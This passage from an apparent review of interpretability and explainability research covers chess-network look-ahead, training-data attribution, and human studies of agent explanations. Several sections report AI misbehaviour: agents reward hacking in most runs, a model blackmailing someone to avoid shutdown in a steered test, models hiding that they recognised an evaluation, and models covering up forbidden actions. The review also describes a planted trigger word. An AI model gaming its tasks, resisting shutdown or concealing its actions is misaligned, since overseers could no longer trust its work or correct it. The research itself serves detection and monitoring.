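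These results concern positions in which look-ahead was especially likely. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent replies by capturing on the square where the first piece landed. The effects were weaker in puzzles without such a capture. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that it does, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this depends heavily on the position.

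Look-ahead does not always determine Leela's move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles where Leela fails to settle on the correct move, and attributes the failures to learned preferences that override look-ahead. Someone who has found the look-ahead mechanism therefore can't assume that Leela will follow it in a new position.

The measurements also do not show where the mechanism came from. Imitating the results of a search is a plausible reason for a network to learn look-ahead, but testing this would require training a comparable network on something else.

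### Signals of cheating in language models

Researchers now use the same methods on language models that work as agents. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) covers three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three sets of agent tasks. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, counting cases such as copying a remembered solution despite instructions to solve the problem from scratch.

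Researchers wrote simple code examples with and without cheating, then found a direction in the activations by difference in means, subtracting the average activations for the examples without cheating from the average for those with it. To check what the direction represents, they looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage was about designing computers to do well on speed tests, and another was about an image-processing agent that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports that probes for this signal caught reward hacking that monitors reading the chain of thought had missed.

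A signal that reliably accompanies cheating is enough for an alarm, but to say that the signal explains the cheating, a researcher would also have to suppress the signal and see whether the cheating stops. A successful probe is not enough to justify the word "know" in the title.

Anthropic describes an edit in the opposite direction. In a test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognised the test and refused to take part. Strengthening one feature related to desperation made the model blackmail the person, whereas strengthening similar-looking features had no effect. This shows that the feature can cause blackmail, but not that it is active when a model blackmails someone without the edit.

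Probes usually need labelled examples of the behaviour, which investigators may not have. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, instead chose individual neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. Using them to steer behaviour worked about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training.

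### Translating activations into text

A probe tests only for properties chosen in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that describes activations without such a choice. It uses two copies of the language model. One turns a list of activations into text, and the other estimates the activations from the text alone. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the estimates as close as possible to the original activations.

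This training does not directly reward descriptions for being readable or true, but they became more informative as training went on in all three Claude models tested. They could reveal, for example, a user's occupation when the context implied it. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers used the tool to find cases where the model represented that it was under evaluation but did not write this down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with independent methods. Such checks matter because a description can contain an invented detail and still allow a good reconstruction if the second copy has learned to ignore that detail.

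Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts from a model's middle layers. It uses calculations of how a small change in the activations affects what comes later, averaged over many positions in text, but some positions add mostly noise. The October edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a version that groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor results. This version more reliably picks up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

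In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a 3 December post about Anthropic's research, Lindsey (2026) writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

### How complete an account needs to be

The same post announces that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives priority to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Previously, the team had mainly aimed to explain networks fully, by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. Models have exploited real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led them to do so. Newer models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their chains of thought may become less useful for catching problems. Google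 DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that a full account may be more feasible than these teams came to believe. Many researchers had concluded that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons, citing a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks they misread such cases. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the neuron responses examined had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis.

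Some researchers are unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. The two sets of figures measure different things, since researchers can label every neuron without knowing how billions of connections combine them into a decision.

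An incomplete account is enough to show that a mechanism contributes to a behaviour. Mini and colleagues needed only 11 grids to show that the mouse's network uses the position of the cheese. Showing that nothing else contributes is much harder. Disabling those 11 grids might not stop the mouse from seeking cheese, because the network has other ways of tracking it. Similarly, if a monitor finds no sign of cheating in a language model, the model may still be cheating in a way the monitor can't detect.

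## Training records: tracing a behaviour to the data that taught it

A network's activations can show how it produces a behaviour, but not why training gave it that behaviour. A researcher with the training records can look for the experiences responsible by asking whether the agent would still act this way if it had never trained on them.

The most direct test is leave-out retraining. The researcher removes some of the data, trains a new agent with the same settings, and compares it with the original. Testing every trajectory separately could take thousands of training runs, so researchers either remove trajectories in groups or use gradients to estimate what removal would do.

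### Removing groups of trajectories

The simplest case is offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns entirely from a fixed set of recordings. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, attribute such an agent's decisions to groups of trajectories in five steps:

1. A neural network converts each trajectory into a list of numbers.
2. A clustering program groups trajectories with similar lists, and chooses the number of groups itself.
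3. The researchers combine the lists into one summary of the whole dataset, and make another summary of the dataset without each cluster.
4. They train a new agent without each cluster in turn, keeping all other settings the same.
5. To explain an action in a given state, they find the clusters whose removal changes the action most. If several tie, they choose the one whose removal changes the dataset's summary least.

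Researchers sorted 60 training trajectories from a small grid with lava into 10 clusters. Their method attributed the agent's move right in one cell to three trajectories, only one of which passed through that cell. Experience from elsewhere in the grid can matter because the value of a step depends on what comes later on the route.

The results for the submarine game Seaquest are harder to interpret. Whichever cluster the researchers removed, the new agent's action differed from the original's in 90% to 94% of states. Seaquest has 18 actions, so two agents acting at random would differ in about 94%. Without a comparison, such as removing an equal number of random trajectories, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the missing cluster and how much from retraining itself. Two of the eight retrained Seaquest agents had a higher estimated return than the original, although Deshmukh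 and colleagues write that no retrained agent did.

Two teams have repeated the work. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, found partial support for three claims: that training on fewer trajectories lowers the expected return, that trajectories in a cluster share a recognisable pattern, and that distant trajectories can influence a decision. The original experiment was too limited for them to support a fourth claim, that people can pick out the trajectories the method selects. Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, judged the method effective, though people found its explanations harder to interpret in complex environments. Rishav and colleagues object that a long trajectory can mix several behaviours, so they attribute actions to shorter segments.

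Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, extend the method to agents with several objectives, such as a simulated running robot that should be fast but save energy. A user sets how much each objective counts. For each setting, the researchers record the finished agent, cut the recordings into 20-step pieces and cluster them. They then train one copy of the agent on all the pieces and further copies with one cluster missing. With speed and energy weighted equally, the copies earned these returns:

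| Recordings used for training | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 (short, slow hops) | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 (longer, faster strides) | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without cluster 2 (longer, faster strides) | 1,273 | 2,360 |

The results for clusters 0 and 2 make sense, since a copy that never saw slow hops runs faster and one that missed many of the fast strides runs slower. But removing cluster 1 also made the robot faster, even though that cluster contained fast strides. Rajapakse and colleagues report one return for each copy, so the reader can't tell how much the returns would vary between training runs. Their recordings come from the finished agent, so the method shows which of its habits a copy needs. Unlike Deshmukh and colleagues' method, it doesn't show which experiences taught the agent those habits.

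### When the agent collects its own data

Most reinforcement learning is online, meaning the agent learns from its own actions as it goes. Each update changes the policy, and the new policy determines what data the agent collects next. Removing one experience therefore changes the later data too.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes between replaying the original later data to the altered learner and letting the altered learner collect new data. Suppose a warehouse robot takes the west aisle with probability 0.5. On its first run it goes west and gets through quickly, and the update raises the probability to 0.8. Somebody then blocks the aisle permanently. If the robot went west again, it would learn never to take that aisle, but on its second run it happens to go east, learns nothing new, and finishes with the probability still at 0.8.

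If we remove the first update and replay the second run unchanged, the robot's final probability of going west is 0.5, so the first run seems to have raised it by 0.3. The result changes if the robot chooses its second run afresh. With the first update, it goes west 80% of the time and ends with a probability of 0, and otherwise ends at 0.8, which averages 0.16. Without the update, the average is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. By this calculation, the first run lowered the probability by 0.09, because it made the robot more likely to discover the blockage.

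Rege gives a formal example of such a reversal and proves that replays cannot in general show the effect of collecting new data, even if we know the result of replaying every possible continuation. We can calculate the effect from logs when the learner influences later data only through known action probabilities and the logs cover the actions the altered learner might take.

Researchers therefore often settle for replay. *D'BEAST* (2026) does this for driving agents, replaying a fixed log exactly except that it removes either a whole update or only the penalty for a bad event. This can separate the effect of the penalty from that of the rest of the experience. In *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024) avoid retraining for agents that reuse stored experiences. They let each experience train only part of the network, so the other part approximates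 a network that was never trained on it. They used this to find and delete harmful experiences, which significantly improved agents that had been performing badly. But the technique has to be in place from the start of training, so it can't explain an agent already trained in the usual way.

### Gradients within one round

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, sidestep the problem by looking at one round of training at a time. They study PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used online algorithm. In each round, the current policy acts for a while and fills a buffer with records. Each record includes a state, an action and an advantage estimate Â, which says how much better the action was than the critic expected. PPO then adjusts the policy several times to raise the average of

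min(rÂ, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â),

where r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and clip keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, there is nothing more to gain from a good action once its probability has risen by 20%, which limits how far the policy moves before it collects new data.

The buffer stays fixed within a round, so a record can affect the policy only through the updates. Hu and colleagues choose a target f, such as the log-probability of a particular action, and score record i by

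Iᵢ = Σⱼ ∇f(θⱼ) · ∇L(θⱼ, zᵢ),

where θⱼ is the list of network parameters at update j, L is the PPO objective for record zᵢ, and the sum covers the updates that used the record. Each gradient ∇ is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that quantity fastest. A positive score means that training on the record also raises the target.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, and the gradient for the log-probability of braking is (2, 1). A record with gradient (1, 0.5) scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. With a step size of 0.01, training on it raises the log-probability by about 0.025, which multiplies the probability of braking by about 1.025. A record with gradient (−1, 1) scores −1 and makes braking slightly less likely. A third, with gradient (10, −16), scores 20 − 16 = 4. It scores higher than the first because its gradient is so large, even though that gradient is almost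 at right angles to the braking gradient. Dividing each score by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine, which measures direction alone. The cosine is 1 for the first record and 0.09 for the third.

Hu and colleagues used the action target to follow how a simulated car learned to slow down behind another vehicle. Early in training, the highest-scoring records were ones where slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, regardless of traffic. Later, they came mainly from situations where the car was close behind another. Near the end of training, most scores were close to zero and noisy, so the method revealed little about those last rounds.

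A second target approximates the return by weighting the log-probability of each action in the buffer by its advantage. The lowest-scoring records under this target often had badly wrong advantage estimates, such as a positive estimate for a step away from the goal. Removing low-scoring records before each update cut the number of rounds needed to match standard training by 20% to 67% across six environments, while removing a similar number at random made training worse. For a 2.7-billion-parameter language model learning to write less toxic text, the method cut total running time to about a quarter.

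These gains show that the scores identify unhelpful records as a group, but not that any particular record caused a particular action. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning.

*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tracks how the effect of removing a record would spread through later updates and the data that later policies collect. In a spacecraft-landing game, some records that looked harmful within their own round helped in the long run. Filtering records with these longer-range influence scores required 42.8% fewer rollouts on average than standard training.

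They also checked their predictions by retraining for two rounds, collecting new data in the second. The predictions correlated only weakly with the actual effects, with rank correlations of 0.19 for one simulated robot and 0.22 for another, but a simple gradient product did worse, at 0.06 and 0.14. Ignoring the influence on later data made almost no difference, but that influence had little time to build up over two rounds.

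### BehaviorTrace: a test with a known cause

Improved training is indirect evidence that an attribution method works. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in a language model and checked whether gradient methods could find the rollouts responsible. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was taught to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". It was first trained on 10 written examples for 200 steps, then with reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 reinforcement learning steps, a randomly chosen half of the rollouts could earn a bonus of 8 for containing QZXBT. The rollouts that received the bonus are the known cause of the behaviour.

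To confirm that such rollouts teach the behaviour, Nautiyal used leave-out retraining in a closely matched earlier setup, where the bonus was available throughout. Nautiyal measured the behaviour as the share of 20 test prompts that elicited QZXBT. Removing the rewarded rollouts lowered this share by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on three random seeds, while removing an equal number of other rollouts did not change it on any seed. This comparison, which the Seaquest study lacked, makes the planted cause credible.

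The training algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which is common for language models and needs no critic. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and GRPO calculates the advantage of response i from its reward rᵢ:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation.

If four responses receive rewards of 8, 0, 0 and 0, their advantages are 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give the same advantages. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

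Nautiyal first computed one gradient for each training step and used several standard methods to rank the steps by how similar their gradients were to a target, the gradient for producing QZXBT. He scored each ranking by taking as many top-ranked rollouts as there were rewarded rollouts in total, then calculating the share that had been rewarded. As a control, he also ranked the steps by gradient size alone.

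| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method with a target | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

Gradient size alone did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance, and beat the best targeted method on two seeds. GRPO calculates advantages from reward differences within each group, so a step has a large gradient when many of its groups contain differing rewards, and the planted bonus created such differences. The targeted methods had mostly located the steps at which the model was learning anything at all, but without the gradient-size comparison, their scores would suggest that they had located the behaviour.

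Among the early steps with nonzero gradients, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance, as did a random ranking. The methods could hardly have done better, because all the rollouts in a step shared one gradient. A version restricted to the most recent rollouts, as in Hu and colleagues' method, scored zero because the planted rollouts came much earlier.

### The fluency confound

Nautiyal needed a separate gradient for each rollout to compare them individually. The logs did not include the rollouts' text, so he generated new responses from the model checkpoint saved at step 100. He then measured how often a method ranked a response containing QZXBT above one from the same group without it. Random guessing would score 0.5.

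By then 82% to 93% of responses contained QZXBT, so a response without it was unusual for the model. A method could therefore do well just by favouring fluent responses, those the model gave a high average probability per word or word-piece. On seed 2, fluency alone scored 0.724, gradient size 0.721 and the main targeted method 0.669. On the other seeds too, fluency did at least as well as every gradient method in the same batch of responses.

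After statistically removing the effect of fluency, the results depended on the seed:

| Ranking, with fluency controlled | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Gradient size | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

A researcher who had run only seed 1 would have concluded that direction identifies the behaviour and size does not, the opposite of the conclusion from seed 0 alone. When the same seed-1 model generated a new batch of responses, its direction score fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is not clearly above chance. No seed met the success standard Nautiyal had set in advance.

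One signal held on all three seeds. Nautiyal took the gradient for the QZXBT tokens alone, instead of the whole response, and compared it with a target built from places where the model had written the word. The cosine similarities were 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295, compared with −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111 for a target built by putting QZXBT at the start of an artificial reply. The target's context matters, and averaging over a whole response can hide the signal from the few tokens that carry the behaviour. But the test did not measure whether the signal could pick out the rewarded rollouts. It also covered only a single distinctive token, whereas a habit such as flattery has no single word to look for.

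Nautiyal turned these problems into a checklist for anyone evaluating attribution in reinforcement learning:

- Show that the method beats a ranking by gradient size alone.
- Work out the best achievable score and the chance score before deciding what counts as success.
- Check that the recorded gradients cover the parameters involved in the behaviour. An earlier version of the experiment had kept only the first 65,536 parameters, which left out those for QZXBT.
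- Build the target from text in which the behaviour really occurs.
- Compare the method with fluency, and control for fluency in the results.
- Repeat the work with several seeds and several batches of responses.

The study covers one small model, one algorithm and one planted word, so it does not prove that gradient attribution always fails. The gradient-size problem depends on how GRPO scales advantages and may differ under PPO. But the planted word should have been an easy case, since a text search combined with the reward records would nearly have identified the rewarded rollouts.

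### Claims about a single rollout

These experiments fall far short of showing that a single rollout taught a behaviour. About 9% of the roughly 16,000 rollouts in each main run were rewarded, or around 1,500, and most of those reinforced the same behaviour, so the agent would probably have learned it without any one of them. The effect of removing one would also be very hard to detect, because the final behaviour measure was 1.00, 0.40 and 0.70 on three seeds with identical settings, and a single test prompt changes it by 0.05.

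Claims about groups are easier to test. Nautiyal's retraining supports the claim that the rewarded rollouts together strengthened the habit, but only relative to what the earlier training had taught. On one seed of the matched setup, the model still produced QZXBT on about 65% of test prompts after the rewarded rollouts were removed, because the written examples had already taught it the association.

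A behaviour that nobody planted may not trace back to a small group of training examples. Nautiyal cites Blank and colleagues (2026), who found that the source of a model's sycophancy was spread so widely through its preference data that filtering it out would have meant discarding much of the dataset. In such a case, a developer may learn more by removing a whole reward signal than by searching for a rollout that caused the behaviour. Companies have examined this kind of cause in reviews of their own models.

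## Human studies: whether explanations help people predict an agent

An explanation can be faithful to a policy and still leave its reader unable to predict what the agent will do next. Researchers need to test explanations with people to find out whether they help, but they rarely do. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, cite a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, of which only 16 included a user study.

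### What the studies measure

Some researchers ask participants to predict the agent's next action or to choose the better of two agents. Others ask questions about the policy, such as what goal the agent is pursuing. Researchers can mark all these answers right or wrong. Many studies also include self-reports, in which participants rate how clear, satisfying or trustworthy an explanation is, or how confident they feel.

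Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers rely too much on self-reports and should measure what an explanation enables people to do. They compare several tests. Predictions of the next action are easy to mark, but an agent may take thousands of actions, and someone who predicts the next one correctly may still not know the agent's goal. Asking for the overall goal avoids this, but requires researchers to train several agents on different rewards. Asking for the next sub-goal would be useful in long tasks, but there is no agreed way to establish what an agent's sub-goal is.

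Each test also excludes some explanations. For example, a next-action test can't be used with an explanation that states the next action, because the explanation gives away the answer. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a condition with no explanation, because participants may do well just by knowing the game.

Ratings can rise while test scores stay the same because people don't need to understand an agent to rate an explanation of it. Someone who watches five clips of an agent cannot judge what the clips leave out. A paragraph that gives a reason for every action may seem complete even if the reasons are wrong. Participants have no way to correct a false impression unless they find out how well they predicted the agent.

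### Choosing the better agent

To test HIGHLIGHTS, Amir and Amir trained three Ms Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Their average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Forty crowd workers watched summaries of two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct choice. Every participant saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips and clips from the start of play.

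Participants chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips (odds ratio 2.38) or opening clips (odds ratio 12.09). If people were right half the time without HIGHLIGHTS, these ratios would correspond to success rates of about 70% and 92% with it. The opening clips were a weak baseline because the best agent happened to take more risks early on and some viewers expected it to die soon. Compared with random clips, HIGHLIGHTS helped significantly only when people chose between the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games.

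A second experiment with 48 people gave stronger results. HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips for all three pairs of agents, with an odds ratio of 3.06. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which avoids similar clips, improved on HIGHLIGHTS only for the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart. Participants were no more confident with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, although they chose better. Amir and Amir suggest that people did not know what the clips had left out.

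Amitai and Amir showed that HIGHLIGHTS works less well when both agents being compared are competent. They randomly assigned 74 crowd workers to watch either HIGHLIGHTS clips or disagreement clips and choose the better agent in each pair. The three agents played Frogger, with average scores of about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. People who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips often failed to pick the best agent, even though it scored about twice as much as the others. Some called it indecisive, probably because of one clip in which the frog leapt between logs. People who watched disagreement clips chose correctly significantly more often for all three pairs.

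The disagreement clips also showed both agents on one screen, whereas the HIGHLIGHTS group watched a separate video of each. The experiment therefore supports the tool as a whole but does not establish how much of the improvement came from its choice of clips.

Results were mixed when 45 people had to say which of two highway agents had more of a given trait, such as keeping its distance. For one pair of agents, people gave significantly more correct answers with disagreement clips than with HIGHLIGHTS clips, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent happened to be misleading. For the other pair, the difference was not significant, and people did somewhat worse with the disagreement clips on one question. Neither experiment found a significant difference in confidence or satisfaction, so ratings can also fail to reflect a real improvement.

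### Predicting actions from examples

Lage and colleagues gave each of 147 crowd workers one summary of an agent's behaviour and asked them to predict nine of its actions in situations the summary didn't show. The researchers had chosen each summary's examples to suit either a reader who imitates the agent or one who infers its goal.

| Environment | Examples for an imitator | Examples for a goal-inferring reader | Random guessing |
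|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% correct | 33% correct | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 38% correct | 37% correct | 20% |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described reasoning like an imitator, and only one participant described inferring a goal. Examples chosen for an imitator matched this reasoning and significantly improved participants' predictions. On the grid, 27% described inferring a goal, 15% described imitation, and the rest gave descriptions too vague to classify. The type of summary made no significant difference there.

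How people reasoned about the grid seemed to matter more. Those who described inferring a goal were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described imitation. But the groups had only 20 and 11 people, and participants chose their own way of reasoning, so those who looked for a goal may also have been more careful.

People did much worse than the simulations suggested. Simulated readers had scored between 67% and 100% on the same questions when the examples matched their way of reasoning. Some human participants thought the grid agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that it responded only to colours. A summary can therefore contain enough information to reconstruct a policy without enabling a person to do so.

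Zhang and colleagues tested their causal graphs on eight experienced players of strategy games, who predicted what would happen next in MicroRTS. All eight answers were correct when players had a causal graph, compared with four of eight when they had Shapley values and could look back at earlier moments. The players gave the graphs average ratings above 4 out of 5 on most questions. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory, and a couple of lucky guesses could have changed the result a lot. A loop in a graph confused one player until the experimenter explained it, so people might do worse without such help.

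### Answering questions about a team

Boggess and colleagues recruited 20 people through university mailing lists to test summaries of agent teams. The new summaries listed which agents did each task and the order the tasks had to follow, using rules taken from the Hasse diagrams. The baseline summaries instead showed a separate graph of likely task sequences for each agent. With each kind of summary, participants answered six questions, such as whether one task must always come before another. They averaged 4.25 correct answers with the new summaries and 3.1 with the baseline, a significant difference.

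Participants rated seven qualities, including understanding, satisfaction and trustworthiness, but only completeness scored significantly higher than the baseline. This is weak evidence of an improvement, since seven independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 30% of the time. Participants knew their scores before they gave these ratings, so they had some idea how much each kind of summary had helped them. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people may have liked the baseline's familiar flowchart layout.

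In a separate experiment, 21 people used written answers to questions about when agents do a task, why they don't do it, and what they do next. With the new explanations, participants predicted the team's behaviour significantly better on all three types of question. They also rated these explanations higher on all seven qualities.

The researchers built their own baseline because they knew of no earlier method for such teams. The baseline merged separate explanations of each agent and left out conditions that might or might not apply. The experiment therefore shows that people benefit from information about uncertain conditions and cooperation between agents, but it does not show how the method would compare with another that also provides this information.

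### Text against video

Admoni and colleagues found a clear gap between participants' preferences and their performance. They analysed data from 192 people recruited online, who watched an agent for two minutes and then rated a text summary by GPT-4 Turbo and a video summary by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Participants rated the text higher on every measure, including clarity, usefulness and accuracy, and 75.5% considered it the better summary.

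Participants then received either text or video summaries of three agents and, for each summary, tried to identify the agent from three 20-second clips. Both groups did better than guessing, but the differences between them were not significant for any agent and did not all favour the same format. For one agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

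The two formats may still differ in usefulness. A study of this size would have had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference if about 50% of one group and 70% of the other had answered correctly, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. Still, the strong preference for text is clearly a poor guide to how much the text helped.

The participants' comments suggest a reason for this preference. One liked the text because it explained why the agent turned at seemingly random corners. But any reason the language model gave was a guess based on the agent's behaviour, and participants could not check it against the network.

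### Four explanations of the same agents

Towers and colleagues compared how well four kinds of explanation helped people identify an agent's goal. They trained Ms Pac-Man agents with four different rewards: for eating dots, for eating power pills and ghosts, for surviving, and for losing a life quickly. One hundred people recruited online then tried to identify an agent's goal from an explanation, answering four questions for each kind of explanation. They also rated how well each kind had helped them understand the goal.

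| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent after a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Random guessing would score 25%, and only the video clearly beat this for all four goals. The reward charts helped mainly with the agent that was trying to lose a life, because it was the only one that expected negative rewards and people could identify it by the minus sign. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. For example, people most often thought that the agent trying to lose a life was trying to eat dots.

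People's ratings of the explanations did not match how accurately they predicted the agent. They rated the next-action sentences almost as highly as the videos, although their accuracy was 24 percentage points lower with the sentences. They rated the reward charts lowest, but these produced the second-highest accuracy. Participants were also confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers based on next-action sentences, but only about 28% of those answers were correct. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy for the videos, where 31% of "unconfident" answers and 60% of "very confident" answers were correct.

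This is good evidence against relying on self-reports, but the ranking of the methods is less certain. Towers helped develop the two highest-scoring methods. Both show what the agent will do or receive in future, which suits a question about goals. A saliency map describes a single decision and might do better on another task. Some participants also said that the survey or the explanations confused them.

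The researchers also counted an answer as correct if it named the reward used in training. But an agent can learn to pursue something else that earned the same reward, as happened in CoinRun, and a participant who correctly noticed this would have been marked wrong. Towers and colleagues saw their agents occasionally act in ways that did not suit their goals, so some of the errors may not be the participants' fault.

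### Checking the work of a language-model agent

People who use language-model agents often have to decide whether the agent's finished work is correct. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people do this with an agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

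In the first study, participants used the agent's standard display, which lists its actions alongside summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a transcript. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. Those who approved a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable, even though the agent had made a mistake in carrying it out.

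For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. Each participant judged four results with this interface and four with a version of the standard display. Half of the results were wrong.

Participants judged 37 of 48 results correctly with the new interface and 35 of 48 with the standard one. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each interface, so the difference came entirely from their rejecting two more correct results with the standard one. When they caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the standard one. When they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the standard one.

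The interface may have caused this false confidence. It put a green tick beside each requirement that the transcript described as complete, even if the transcript was wrong. The study had only 12 participants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval only just excludes zero. Participants could also search the web and do the task themselves, which may have reduced any difference in accuracy. Several said they would make less effort in everyday use.

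### Brief tests on well-understood agents

Most participants in these studies had little time to learn about the agent and the explanation. In the study by Towers and colleagues, the median participant took 14 minutes to learn four kinds of explanation and answer 16 questions about goals. Engineers who spend weeks with an agent might learn to use a saliency map or a reward chart much better. Practice might also make them more willing to trust a misleading explanation, and these studies can't show which effect would be stronger.

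The participants were mostly crowd workers, students or employees of one company, and many of the samples were small. Collecting many answers from each person only partly makes up for this. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), 20 people made 400 judgments about what a language model had learned to aim for. The statistical test compares their success rate with guessing and assumes the judgments are independent. But someone who misunderstands the task may get many questions wrong, so 400 judgments from 20 people provide less evidence than 400 judgments from 400 different people.

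Nearly all the agents also played simple games or moved around small grids. Gyevnar and Towers accept such environments as a first step but want researchers to test explanations in settings closer to real use. Explanations that help with a Pac-Man agent may not help with one that has thousands of possible actions and sees only part of its surroundings.

Researchers also tend to choose agents they already understand, because they need to know the right answers. For example, they know which Pac-Man agent is better because they trained it for longer, and which car should keep its distance because they wrote its reward. Developers most need explanations when they don't know why an agent behaves as it does, but few studies test explanations then.

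Researchers can check people's predictions of an agent's actions by running the agent, even if they don't know why it acts as it does. For example, they could show people a summary of the CoinRun agent's behaviour in its training levels and ask where it will go when the coin is somewhere else. The participants in the studies above made predictions in the same kind of environment that the explanation described, so their scores do not show whether an explanation would have warned them of a failure in a different kind of environment.

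## Case reports: investigations of language-model agents

The human studies mostly tested explanations of agents that researchers already understood. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to explain unexpected behaviour by their own models. They could use the models' chains of thought and training records, and Anthropic could also rerun a model from the middle of a transcript. But there was far more material than people could read.

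### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the search for the source of a mostly harmless habit. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI began to look for a cause.

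ChatGPT let users choose a personality for the model. One of these, Nerdy, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in all other responses. OpenAI argued that a habit picked up from the internet would have been more evenly spread across personalities. But this is only a correlation. People who chose Nerdy may have asked about different things, such as fantasy games, and the personality's system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation) already called for playful language.

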